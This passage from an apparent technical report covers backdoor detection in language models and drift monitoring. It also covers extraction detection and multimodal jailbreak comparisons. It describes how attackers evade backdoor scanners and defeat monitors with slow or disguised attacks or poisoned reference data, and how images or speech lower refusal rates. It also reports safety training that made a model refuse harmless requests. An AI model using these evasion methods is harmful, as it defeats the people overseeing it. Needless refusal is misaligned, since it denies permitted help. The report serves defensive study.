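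An auditor would not have the real trigger, so the method depends on the test set containing related prompts. That works for a trigger with a meaning, such as a topic or tone, but not for a random string of characters, which has no related prompts. The researchers also placed a few groups near the triggers by hand, which made the search easier than it would be in practice.

The output is a ranking of prompts, so an auditor still has to judge whether any high-scoring group looks suspicious and decide whether the model has a backdoor. Even a clean model has a highest-scoring group, and if its scores followed a normal distribution, about 26 of the 518 groups would exceed the study's 5% threshold by chance.

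An attacker who knows about the method can try to train the backdoored model to resemble the clean one. In the Harry Potter model, the strongest attempt pushed the group that revealed the backdoor from 1st to 86th in the ranking, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. This is encouraging, though the researchers tested the attack on only one backdoor. All the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method also needs a clean model similar enough to the suspect model to imitate it.

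### Searching without access to the weights

A company that can only send prompts and read answers has fewer options. Hasan and Hossain tested one that takes little compute, which is to feed each answer back to the model as the next prompt. The text should gradually drift towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning, including the backdoor.

In one experiment, researchers planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They then ran the loop from 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke, with up to ten steps for each. The loop activated a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model (19%), while sending the same prompt ten times activated one in only a single combination. The loop succeeded at least once on five of the six models, and a tester needs only one success to expose a model.

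The test conditions favored the method. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, far more than a careful attacker would use. The triggers included natural requests such as "show my login credentials", which, unlike a random string, can come up in a conversation by chance. The tester also knew what a malicious answer looked like, because the models had learned to reply with the name of an attack.

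Even then, the loop raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama-3.2. One came from a mention of surveillance cameras and the other from a science-fiction story the model invented. The loop raised only one alarm on the backdoored version, so a tester comparing the two by number of alarms would have judged the clean version to be the backdoored one. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still exposed five models, but the researchers found this out after seeing the results, so the four-step limit needs testing on new models.

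### When most alarms are false

About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors, and more than three quarters of those in Microsoft's test did. Among the models that a company might download, the proportion is probably far lower, and this changes what an alarm means. If π is the share of models with backdoors, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

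πs / ( πs + (1 − π)f )

If 10 of the 10,000 models in a repository have backdoors, a detector that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models will flag about 9 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones. Only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. In a test where half the models had backdoors, 99% of its alarms would be correct.

The 88% comes from Microsoft's scanner, but the 1% false-alarm rate is invented, because 13 clean models are too few to estimate such a low rate. With no false alarms among 13 models, the true rate could be as high as 21%, which would mean about 2,000 false alarms in this repository. For at least half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1 in 1,100. Showing that the rate is this low with 95% confidence would take about 3,400 clean models with no false alarms, by the rule of three.

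False alarms matter less with methods that reconstruct a trigger, because engineers can check them quickly. Microsoft's scanner produces a specific string, so an engineer can put it in front of a few dozen prompts and see what the model does. Checking all 109 flagged models in the example might take a few days. Weight analysis produces only a suspicion score, so the company has to discard the model or start a longer investigation.

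In the example, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000, assuming the detector catches 88% of the backdoors that real attackers use. The evidence for the 88% figure is limited to one trigger and one response. For a kind of backdoor that the detector cannot find, a clean result would leave the probability almost unchanged.

If an alarm is correct, discarding the model is usually safer than repairing it. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying two fractions, the proportional reduction in the backdoor's success rate and the share of the model's general ability that was preserved, so a perfect repair would score 1. On a leaderboard from the language-model repair round in late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely, even after finding it.

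## Drift monitoring and whether it reveals tampering

A weakness that every test before release misses may still show up as drift once the model is in use. Experiments suggest that drift monitoring can reveal large, sudden attacks but is much worse at revealing slow or rare ones.

### Input drift, output drift and concept drift

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to flag fraudulent card payments. Input drift is a change in the payments, such as more foreign purchases in summer. Output drift is a change in the classifier's answers, such as flagging 3% of payments instead of 1%. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If fraudsters switch from buying televisions to gift cards, a gift-card purchase is more likely to be fraudulent than an identical one was last year.

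A fraud classifier f takes a payment x and predicts y, whether the payment is fraudulent. Input drift is a change in P(x), output drift is a change in P(f(x)), and concept drift is a change in P(y | x). A fixed classifier always gives the same output for the same payment, so its outputs can drift only if its inputs do. If the outputs have drifted and the inputs in fact have not, somebody has probably changed the model or the software around it.

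Concept drift can do harm without visible input drift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which examines fraud detection, describes fraudsters who adapt their payments to look like legitimate ones. The inputs still match the bank's earlier data, but the classifier misses more fraud.

The direct way to notice this is to track the classifier's errors. The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), for example, measures the distance between consecutive errors and signals drift when they come closer together. But this requires knowing the correct answers, and the bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer complains weeks later. Until then, the bank can only monitor the classifier's inputs and outputs.

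### Three ways to measure drift

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares the values of one feature, such as the amount of each payment, in a reference window and a recent window:

D = max over z of | F₀(z) − F₁(z) |

F₀(z) is the share of values in the reference window that are at most z, and F₁(z) is the same share in the recent window. If 50% of last month's payments were for 20 euros or less and 60% of this month's are, D is at least 0.1. With n payments in each window, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). A D of 0.1 is therefore significant only if each window has at least about 370 payments.

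The population stability index, common in banking, sorts the values into bins and compares the share in each:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln( qᵢ / pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the share of reference values in bin i, and qᵢ is the share of recent values. For a feature with two bins that moves from 50/50 to 60/40, the index is

0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04

Analysts often treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. These conventional thresholds ignore sample size. With 10,000 payments in each window, chance would almost never move a feature from 50/50 to 60/40, yet that shift gives an index of only 0.04, which counts as stable. With ten bins and only 100 payments in each window, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18.

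Both measures apply to one feature at a time. This works for payments, which a few dozen numbers can describe, but a single pixel of a photograph or word of a message means little by itself. Monitors for images and text therefore usually use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar inputs get similar lists.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole sets of embeddings:

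MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different inputs from the reference window, and y and y′ are different inputs from the recent one. The kernel k scores how similar two inputs are, from 1 for identical embeddings down to almost 0 for very different ones. If the average similarity is 0.6 both within each window and between the windows, MMD² is 0. If only the average between the windows falls to 0.5, MMD² rises to 0.2. MMD has no standard alarm level, so a company has to set its own by comparing windows of ordinary traffic with each other. Auditors also use MMD to check commercial model services.

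### Detection depends on the size of the shift and the sample

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting drift in pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They altered the pictures by adding noise, rotating them, removing some of one class, or making small changes designed to fool a classifier. The best method overall ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the probabilities that an image classifier gave as output, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. It detected these shares of the shifts:

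| Recent pictures | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

With 1,000 pictures, the method detected 84% of shifts that affected all of them, but only 54% of those that affected a tenth. An attacker who controls a small part of the traffic is therefore harder to detect than a fault that affects all of it.

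Some of the shifts it found were harmless. The method flagged the standard split of the digit collection into training and test pictures, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. It also flagged a collection of objects photographed from new angles, although the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. Both alarms correctly detected a change in the data, but neither change was caused by tampering.

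### Attacks in language-model traffic

More recent experiments test whether drift monitors detect model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. Extraction changes the traffic but not the model, so it is a useful test of whether a monitor can detect an attack in progress.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied MMD to query embeddings in windows of 1,500 queries. They set the threshold using only ordinary queries, then mixed in queries from four types of extraction attack. MMD detected 59.0% of windows in which 5% of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% at 10%, and all of them at 25%. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary windows.

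On five of the 14 combinations of attack and ordinary traffic, increasing the window size from 100 to 1,500 queries raised the detection rate for a 5% attack from 1.2% to 74.4%. The detection rate for a 5% attack also varied with the choice of embedding, from 52.0% to 72.1% across five text encoders.

The researchers also adapted six other detectors to the same task. One based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query lies from the average of ordinary ones, detected 70.5% of the 5% attacks, more than MMD did, but flagged 14.2% of ordinary windows. The other five had false-alarm rates between 7.3% and 16.8%. A company that checked 100 windows a day with the Mahalanobis detector would get about 14 false alarms, and its staff might soon stop investigating them.

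MMD's false-alarm rate was higher when Khilar (2026) tested it on real chatbot conversations in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. Khilar recalculated the threshold over time, aiming for false alarms in 1% of ordinary weeks, but got them in 11.6%. The rate was probably higher because Khilar tested on later weeks, when users may have been asking about different things, whereas Liu and colleagues drew their reference and test queries from the same collections.

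Khilar's own detector looks for groups of accounts whose queries shift in the same direction, and compares them with the most coordinated groups of ordinary users in past weeks. In a final test on 17 weeks of traffic not used in its design, it caught simple extraction campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. However, the attacker controlled 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that combined a low false-alarm rate with a useful detection rate. A large provider would usually face much smaller shares. For example, 50 accounts among 100,000 are 0.05%.

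Attackers can also disguise their queries. Mixing ordinary prompts into every account lowered the detection rate of one version of Khilar's detector from 85% to between 21% and 24%, though a later version still caught these campaigns in 50% to 96% of the final weeks. Disguise also makes the queries less useful for copying a model. In Khilar's tests, campaigns that evaded every detector gave the copied model at most 42% of the improvement that an undisguised campaign gave. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off on a sentiment task, where queries chosen to resemble normal traffic lowered detection of a 5% attack from 84% to 70%, but also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

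### Choosing a reference window

A company can compare new traffic with a fixed reference, such as the model's training data, or with a rolling one, such as the past eight weeks of traffic. A fixed reference becomes outdated as users change. Thresholds that Khilar set once, on early weeks, produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. A rolling reference adapts to ordinary change, but also to a gradual attack.

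Suppose attack traffic's share of all traffic grows by one percentage point a week, and the monitor compares each week with the average of the previous eight. That average lags the current week by four and a half weeks, so the attack's share never exceeds it by more than 4.5 points. After 40 weeks the attack makes up 40% of all traffic, and the monitor still measures a difference of only 4.5 points.

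Khilar tested a version of this by slowly increasing a campaign over the eight weeks used to set the thresholds. Detection fell sharply for all of Khilar's detectors, and almost to zero for two of them.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect more directly by adding attack queries to the supposedly clean reference and recalculating the threshold:

| Attack queries in the reference | False alarms on ordinary windows | 5% attack detected | 10% attack detected |
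|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When attack queries made up 5% of the reference data, the monitor treated a 5% attack as normal and flagged clean traffic as suspicious. At 10%, it missed every 10% attack and raised an alarm on almost every window of clean traffic. So many false alarms might at least prompt someone to inspect the reference data. At 1% there was no such warning, and the monitor caught only half as many 5% attacks as it did with clean reference data.

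Using both a rolling window and an old, trusted set as references would help. The window keeps false alarms manageable, and an occasional comparison with the trusted set can show how far the traffic has moved in total. Someone would still have to work out how much of that movement was legitimate.

### Whether drift indicates poisoning

The experiments on rolling references are consistent with MITRE's cautious claim that drift may indicate tampering. They are harder to reconcile with the rule from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners for telling gradual drift from abrupt attacks, because a patient attacker can make an attack look like ordinary drift.

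The same guidance recommends regular retraining on the latest data to correct for drift. This makes sense for accuracy, but it lets an attacker who can influence that data tamper with the model. The risk is greater when labels arrive late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that poisoned data may then enter a retraining batch before anyone detects it, and that the labels which would normally reveal the damage may themselves be false.

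In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) tested how false labels affect drift detectors. They used five existing detectors, including EDDM, to decide when a classifier should adapt to new data, and ran them on 12 data streams with 5% to 25% of the labels changed at random. At 5% and 10%, the classifiers lost accuracy but still performed acceptably. As the share rose, all five detectors began to fail, and the classifier's accuracy often approached that of random guessing.

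These detectors measure how much the data have changed but don't check whether the new data are genuine, so false labels can trigger needless retraining or slow the response to a real change. Korycki and Krawczyk also injected groups of false examples that formed a consistent pattern, which are harder to filter out as noise. Their own detector, which learns to give less weight to suspicious examples, performed much better, with no sharp decline even when 25% of labels were changed. But they changed the labels at random, and an attacker who knew how the detector worked could choose the changes more carefully.

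Drift alarms may also come at the wrong time. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran the drift detector EDDM on classifiers for the network traffic of internet-connected devices while changing some of the training labels. The alarms did not clearly overlap with the samples whose labels were changed, and the paper warns against treating drift as conclusive proof of poisoning.

As with backdoor detectors, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose poisoning occurs in one week in 100, and the monitor always detects it but also raises an alarm in 12% of ordinary weeks, as Khilar's fixed thresholds did. Then only about 8% of the alarms would be due to poisoning.

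### When the drift detector chooses the training data

Some malware classifiers use drift detection to decide which files to learn from next. This is efficient because the classifier is most likely to get unfamiliar files wrong, but it also lets an attacker influence the training set by submitting unfamiliar files.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied this arrangement with two drift detectors in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. One detector, CADE, converts each file into an embedding and measures its distance from the centre of each known class. CADE counts a file as drifted if it is far from both the malware and the harmless software. Analysts examine the most drifted files, usually 500 in the experiments, and add them to the next training set.

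In the poisoning attack, the attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and uploads them to a service from which the company collects samples. Analysts correctly label these programs harmless, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. The retrained classifier may then learn to associate the trigger with harmless software and let through malware that contains it. To isolate this effect, the researchers assumed that every file added in retraining came from the attacker, which makes the attack easier than usual.

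The drift detector can also make an attack harder. To succeed, a malicious file has to fool the classifier and also stay out of the 500 files that the detector selects for analysts to examine. In one of the datasets, those 500 made up about 8% of the 6,212 new files. Yang and colleagues found that some attacks that worked on the classifier did not work well on the drift detector, because the two models had learned different things. A drift detector that differs from the classifier therefore gives a company some protection, provided that people examine the selected files before the classifier is trained on them.

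### Changes that leave the statistics alone

A monitor can only detect changes in what it measures. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can drift in patterns that common detection methods miss. Monitoring embeddings can also miss changes, since many different inputs can have the same embedding. Rabanser and colleagues note that inputs could change while their compressed representations stayed the same. They think this is very unlikely to happen by accident, but they do not offer their method as a defence against a determined attacker.

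Khilar gives a limit that applies to any monitor of queries, however it works. Suppose groups of ordinary users sometimes behave exactly like the attacker's accounts, and such a group appears in a share π of weeks. A test with a false-alarm rate of α can then detect the attack with probability at most

α / π

Suppose that in one week in ten, a group of genuine users sends traffic that monitoring can't distinguish from an attack. If the company accepts false alarms in only 1% of weeks, it can raise an alarm on at most a tenth of the weeks with such traffic, so it can catch the attack at most 10% of the time. Some real campaigns pass on requests from genuine users, so it may be impossible to distinguish them from ordinary traffic by their content.

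A rare backdoor trigger is hard to detect because it affects too few requests to noticeably change a daily average. If a service receives 50,000 requests a day and one contains the trigger, that request can change the daily rate of any yes-or-no outcome by at most 0.002 percentage points. If the service normally refuses 2% of requests, chance alone gives the daily refusal rate a standard error of 0.06 points, about 30 times as large. The attacker would have to change the outcome of nearly 90 requests in a day for the difference from the previous day to be significant at the 5% level.

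The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic has the same limit, because one request can move a cumulative share by at most 1 in 50,000. More traffic helps the monitor detect changes that affect a fixed share of requests, but makes a single triggered request even harder to detect.

Monitoring the training data for drift is poor at finding small amounts of poison. Poisoning 0.001% of the data, which was enough for the simplest attack in TrojAI's final report, can change the share of examples with any given property by at most 0.001 percentage points. To catch triggers this rare, a company needs a detector that examines each input separately, such as a probe.

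### What to do with an alarm

Drift monitoring is well suited to changes that affect many inputs at once. It can catch the arrival of a new group of users or a broken data pipeline, such as the switch from miles to kilometres in the government guidance. It can also catch a burst of attack traffic or large-scale poisoning. MITRE's catalogue includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, users organised to send it abusive messages, it began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. An attack like this changes both inputs and outputs abruptly, which is consistent with the agencies' rule.

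But legitimate activity can trigger the same alarm. In Khilar's tests, customers who ran a standard set of maths questions from three or ten accounts triggered the detector in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as attackers who were copying the model. In an example from the government guidance, a merger changes how employees use data, and a security model wrongly flags the new pattern as a threat.

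A company can find out whether a shift is harmful without labelling all the new data. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, then checked the original model's answers against the correct labels for the inputs the classifier was most confident were new. If the model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the samples.

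This procedure can't distinguish sabotage from an accident, because both can produce the same errors. To find the cause, the company has to check whether its data pipeline or model has changed, where the new data came from, and which accounts sent it. The agencies recommend keeping signed records of where data came from and every later change to it. Without such records, a company may know when its data changed but be unable to find out who changed it.

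## Experiments comparing text, image and audio inputs

Most of the tests described so far used text, but many models now also accept images and speech. Researchers test whether a model is equally safe in each modality by giving it the same harmful request in two forms and comparing the responses. In these comparisons, models have refused much less often when part of a request was in an image. When a text-to-speech program reads a request aloud, the results are usually closer to those for text.

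### How a language model takes in images and sound

A language model converts each text token into an embedding, which its layers then process. Models that accept images usually have two extra components. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors that describe its contents, and a connector converts them into the same format as the text embeddings. The language model can then process the text and the image together.

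Older voice systems transcribe speech first, so the language model receives only the words. Newer ones process the sound directly. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qwen2.5-Omni does this. The software measures the recording's energy at different frequencies over time, and an audio encoder and connector turn these measurements into embeddings. OpenAI describes its voice model GPT-Live-1 as a single model that handles incoming and outgoing audio.

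Developers often add a vision encoder to a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful text. Those refusals depend on the model's internal activity, and a picture may not produce the same activity as the equivalent words. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, measured this in four open-weight models. In each one, they found the direction d in which the activity for refused text requests differs from the activity for harmless ones. They then calculated how far each input x lies in that direction:

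s(x) = ( e(x) − μ ) · d

Here e(x) is the model's activity at the last token of x in one chosen layer, and μ is the average activity for harmless inputs. The model usually refuses if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests scored above the threshold, but only 43% did when the requests included an image. In LLaVA, the shares were 32% and 0%.

To check that crossing the threshold causes refusals, the researchers altered the models' activity during harmless requests with images. Shifting this activity by τ along d made the models refuse 68% to 92% of these requests. After equally large shifts in the opposite direction or at right angles to d, they refused at most 18%. The models can therefore still refuse requests with images, but harmful ones often fail to trigger a refusal. Further training that moved such requests past the threshold raised the average refusal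 rate to 99% and made the models less than 2% worse at ordinary tasks.

### The same request with and without an image

Zhang and colleagues compared refusal rates on 972 harmful requests, each written once as text alone and once as text with an image:

| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% |
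| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

The average refusal rate for the first four models, which are open-weight, fell from 57.5% to 25.9%. This is a decrease of 31.61 percentage points, which the paper incorrectly gives as 31.61%, and a relative decrease of 55%. Both closed models refused more often than the open-weight average, but their rates also fell, by 26 and 22 points.

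One possible explanation is that the image versions were less explicit. A question about "the object in the picture" contains no alarming words, so a model might answer it without detecting the harmful intent. To check this, the researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash whether the two versions of each harmful request had the same intent. They answered yes for 97% and 98% of pairs, respectively. The researchers also used GPT-5.4-mini to classify the open models' responses that were not refusals. Depending on the model, 83% to 98% of these responses at least partly addressed the harmful request.

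This makes it unlikely that the models simply misunderstood the requests. But two requests with the same intent can differ in how explicit they are, and models may refuse indirect wording less often even when it is all text. A third version, with a written description in place of the image, would help to separate the effect of the image from that of indirect wording. The drop in refusals also overstates the increase in harmful help, because many answers were only partial. In LLaVA-NeXT, 69% of the classified answers addressed the request partly and 25% fully.

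Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, largely avoided the problem of explicitness by moving the harmful text itself into an image. They tested 100 prompts on three models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and measured the attack success rate:

| Model | Harmful text typed | Harmful text in an image |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% |
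| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% |

These figures all come from tests in which the researchers added an instruction warning the model that the prompt was harmful and telling it to refuse. Without the warning, attacks on LLaVA-CoT succeeded 55.6% of the time as text and 70.1% as images, a gap of 14.5 points. Most of the 51.5-point gap was therefore due to the warning working much better on text. The typed prompts also came without an image, which turned off LLaVA-CoT's multimodal reasoning mode, so the location of the text was not the only difference between the tests. For R1-OneVision, the gap is 13.9 points, but with so few prompts, its 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 27 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

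The warning is an example of an update that would look more effective in text-only tests than it is. A company that added it to LLaVA-CoT and tested only typed requests would see attack success fall from 55.6% to zero, although half the image attacks still worked. Yousaf and colleagues tried five other wordings, and the best still left attack success at 22.9% on R1-OneVision and 25.2% on LLaVA-CoT.

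Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. One existing training method cut LLaVA-CoT's average attack success rate from 58.1% to 2.8%, but raised its refusal rate on harmless requests with images from 30.7% to 71.7%. When shown a photograph of a basketball game, the retrained model would not say whether "Shoot!!" was a safe thing to say. An image test suite therefore needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

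Testing on one image suite also cannot replace testing on another. Yousaf and colleagues' training method reduced average attack success on LLaVA-CoT to 1.7% across two collections of attacks, but 30% of the model's responses to BeaverTails-V, a different set of image prompts, were still harmful.

### Text attacks read aloud

Chen and colleagues compared text and speech on five models, four of them open-weight and one a version of GPT-4o. They used 100 harmful requests and scored each response from 0 to 1 according to how specifically and convincingly it helped. They also took three established text attacks and had a text-to-speech program read the prompts aloud. The average scores across the five models were:

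| Input | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Plain requests as text | 0.04 |
| Plain requests as speech | 0.05 |
| Three text attacks, as text | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| The same three attacks, as speech | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| Four attacks designed for audio | 0.23 to 0.62 |

The text attacks were the most successful, but when read aloud they did about as well as attacks designed for audio. An attacker can therefore reuse the many existing text attacks against a voice assistant, even one that accepts only speech. When the researchers developed the prompts on one model and used them on four others, the spoken versions scored 0.48 to 0.71 on average. The two attacks designed for audio-only access scored 0.21 and 0.27.

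InteractiveOmni was an exception to the averages. The three attacks scored 0.68 to 0.94 on it as text but 0.21 to 0.35 as speech, while two attacks designed for audio scored 0.63 and 0.69. A company that tested this model's audio input only with text attacks read aloud would have underestimated the risk.

Chen and colleagues explain these results by how similar a model's internal activity is for text and speech. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they move apart. If the divergence is at most δ, the probability of an unsafe response differs between the two forms by at most

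√( δ / 2 )

The same limit applies to the difference between two average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. At δ = 2 the limit is 1, which is already the largest possible difference. For one attack on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimated divergence was 0.02, which gives a limit of 0.10. The score fell by 0.09, from 0.84 as text to 0.75 as speech. Another attack relied on text formatting that speech does not preserve. Its estimated divergence was 3.33, too large for a useful limit, and its score fell from 0.62 as text to 0.36 as speech. On InteractiveOmni, the estimated divergence was above 3 for all three attacks.

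If text and speech produce similar activity in a model, refusals should carry over from text to speech as well as attacks. The low scores for plain spoken requests suggest that they do, but the result depends on the measure. The share of responses without a stock refusal phrase was 10% for plain text and 26% for plain speech. The models refused less often in speech, but their answers were hardly more harmful.

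*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in one technical category. The researchers, who work at Enkrypt AI, a seller of AI security products, tested three older closed models with requests converted to speech. In most categories the attacks almost never succeeded, but in the technical one they succeeded 19% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% on GPT-4o's audio version. Simple changes to the recordings raised some rates much further. An average over all categories could easily hide such a weakness.

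### When text results are a useful proxy

If a voice system transcribes speech and passes on only the words, a text test suite is a good proxy, although the company still has to test for transcription errors. For models that process sound directly, text results are a reasonable guide to how they handle the same prompts read aloud. In 14 of Chen and colleagues' 15 combinations of attack and model, the attack scored lower as speech than as text, so text tests usually overstated the risk. Text results are a much weaker guide to attacks that exploit the sound itself.

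Text results are a poor proxy for image results and make models look safer than they are, since all six models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison refused less often when a request included an image. Some of the contrast between images and speech may come from the choice of prompts. Zhang and colleagues started with plain requests, many of which the models refused as text, so the refusal rate could fall a long way. Chen and colleagues used attacks that already worked as text, so speech could not make them much more successful. But plain spoken requests also mostly failed to get harmful answers in Chen and colleagues' tests, so the prompts probably don't explain the whole difference.

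For catching regressions, the important question is whether changes in text results match changes in the other modality. A company can measure this for each update:

G = ( image, new − image, old ) − ( text, new − text, old )

The terms are attack success rates, so a positive G means the update did worse on images than on text. For the warning added to LLaVA-CoT, G is (51.5 − 70.1) − (0.0 − 55.6), or 37 points. G was also positive for the GPT releases compared in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. If G has stayed close to zero over many updates, the company has some justification for running its image tests less often. It should run them again whenever it changes the vision encoder or the connector, because the past values came from a different system.

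### What recent system cards report

Many of the models in these comparisons are small or old, and the newest closed models may behave differently. Developers publish some results for those newer models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests with disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did worse on hate by an amount that was not statistically significant. Two smaller models released later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had no significant regressions on these tests and improved significantly on erotic content.

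This is better evidence about current models than LLaVA's refusal rates. However, the card compares versions on a set of image requests, not the same requests with and without images, so it doesn't show whether Astra is safer with text than with images. Its largest reported gains are on jailbreak prompts. On one set about biological risks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of attacks and Astra refused 97.3%. The card's description of those tests doesn't mention images or audio, so the same improvement may not apply to them.

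OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), from July, compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind the earlier Advanced Voice Mode. One set of tests came from users' recordings, and the other from prompts that OpenAI wrote and converted to speech. The share of safe responses in four of the categories was:

| Category | User recordings: old | User recordings: new | Synthetic speech: old | Synthetic speech: new |
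|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

On emotional reliance, the new model did worse with users' recordings but much better with synthetic speech. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous. Testing with synthetic speech alone would have missed this decline, because those tests showed an improvement in every category.

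OpenAI reports that the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 is not statistically significant. If it compared the two versions as independent samples, a fall of this size would be significant with about 270 conversations per version, and 80% power would require about 550. The result is therefore weak evidence that nothing got worse. OpenAI also built the tests around cases that the older models handled badly. This helps find improvements, but it leaves fewer cases that the old model handled well, which are the only ones an update can break.

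In the recordings test, OpenAI transcribed the recordings before generating the model's responses. If the model received the transcripts instead of the sound, the test did not cover anything conveyed only by the speaker's voice. The synthetic test used audio as input, and human testers also tried child-like voices, impersonation and altered sound.

Neither the GPT-Live card nor the image section of the Astra card reports tests with video. OpenAI publishes its results for different modalities in separate documents. By November 2026, its *Deployment safety* page also listed cards for GPT-Live-1.1 and ChatGPT Images 2.6. A company that builds a product from several of these models has to read several cards and test for itself how the models behave together.

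### A test plan for five modalities

Suppose a company's assistant accepts text, images, audio, video and sensor readings. The company has 200 harmful requests, can express each in all five modalities, and wants to compare two versions of the assistant. Testing each modality alone takes 2,000 responses (5 modalities × 200 requests × 2 versions).

Users can also combine modalities. The five modalities can be used alone or together in 31 ways, so testing every combination takes 12,400 responses. Which inputs carry the harmful content also matters. Each modality can be absent, present but harmless, or harmful, which gives 3⁵ = 243 arrangements. Of these, 32 contain nothing harmful and 211 contain at least one harmful input.

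| What the company tests | Arrangements | Responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each modality alone | 5 | 2,000 |
| Single modalities and pairs | 15 | 6,000 |
| Every combination | 31 | 12,400 |
| Every combination, with every placement of harmful content | 211 | 84,400 |

Five answers to each prompt would raise the last figure to 422,000, and adding an equal number of harmless requests would double it again.

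Even the largest plan would have only 200 requests per arrangement. If the versions disagree on 10% of those requests, the smallest regression the company can detect with 80% power is about 6 percentage points. Testing all 31 combinations separately makes regressions harder to detect, because the smallest p-value must be below 0.0016 under the Holm correction. Pooling the results does not solve the problem, because 200 requests in five forms are not 1,000 independent tests.

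The company should begin by testing the inputs that its product accepts and that outsiders can control. Text with an image should come early because the matched comparisons found large gaps there. The company should then test any modalities whose encoder or connector the update changed, starting with the requests that could do the most harm.

A pilot that sent 50 requests for each of the ten pairs to both versions would take 1,000 responses. If the versions disagree on a quarter of the requests, the pilot could detect a regression of about 18 percentage points in a given pair with 80% power. This is enough to decide where to test further, but not to declare a pair safe. The company could test a different random selection of the larger combinations at each release, gradually covering them all.

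The example is unrealistic in that not every request has a version in every modality. Nobody can request malware through lidar readings, and a child-like voice has no equivalent in text. Zhang and colleagues limited their method to harmful requests that someone could also express in words. A company needs separate test cases for risks that exist in only one modality, because converting its text suite will not produce them.

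### Monitoring a transcript or a caption

Once an assistant is in use, the simplest way to monitor speech and images is to transcribe the speech, caption the images and give the resulting text to an existing safety classifier. This takes few resources and can work well for speech. The attacks that Chen and colleagues read aloud consisted entirely of words, so an accurate transcript would preserve them.

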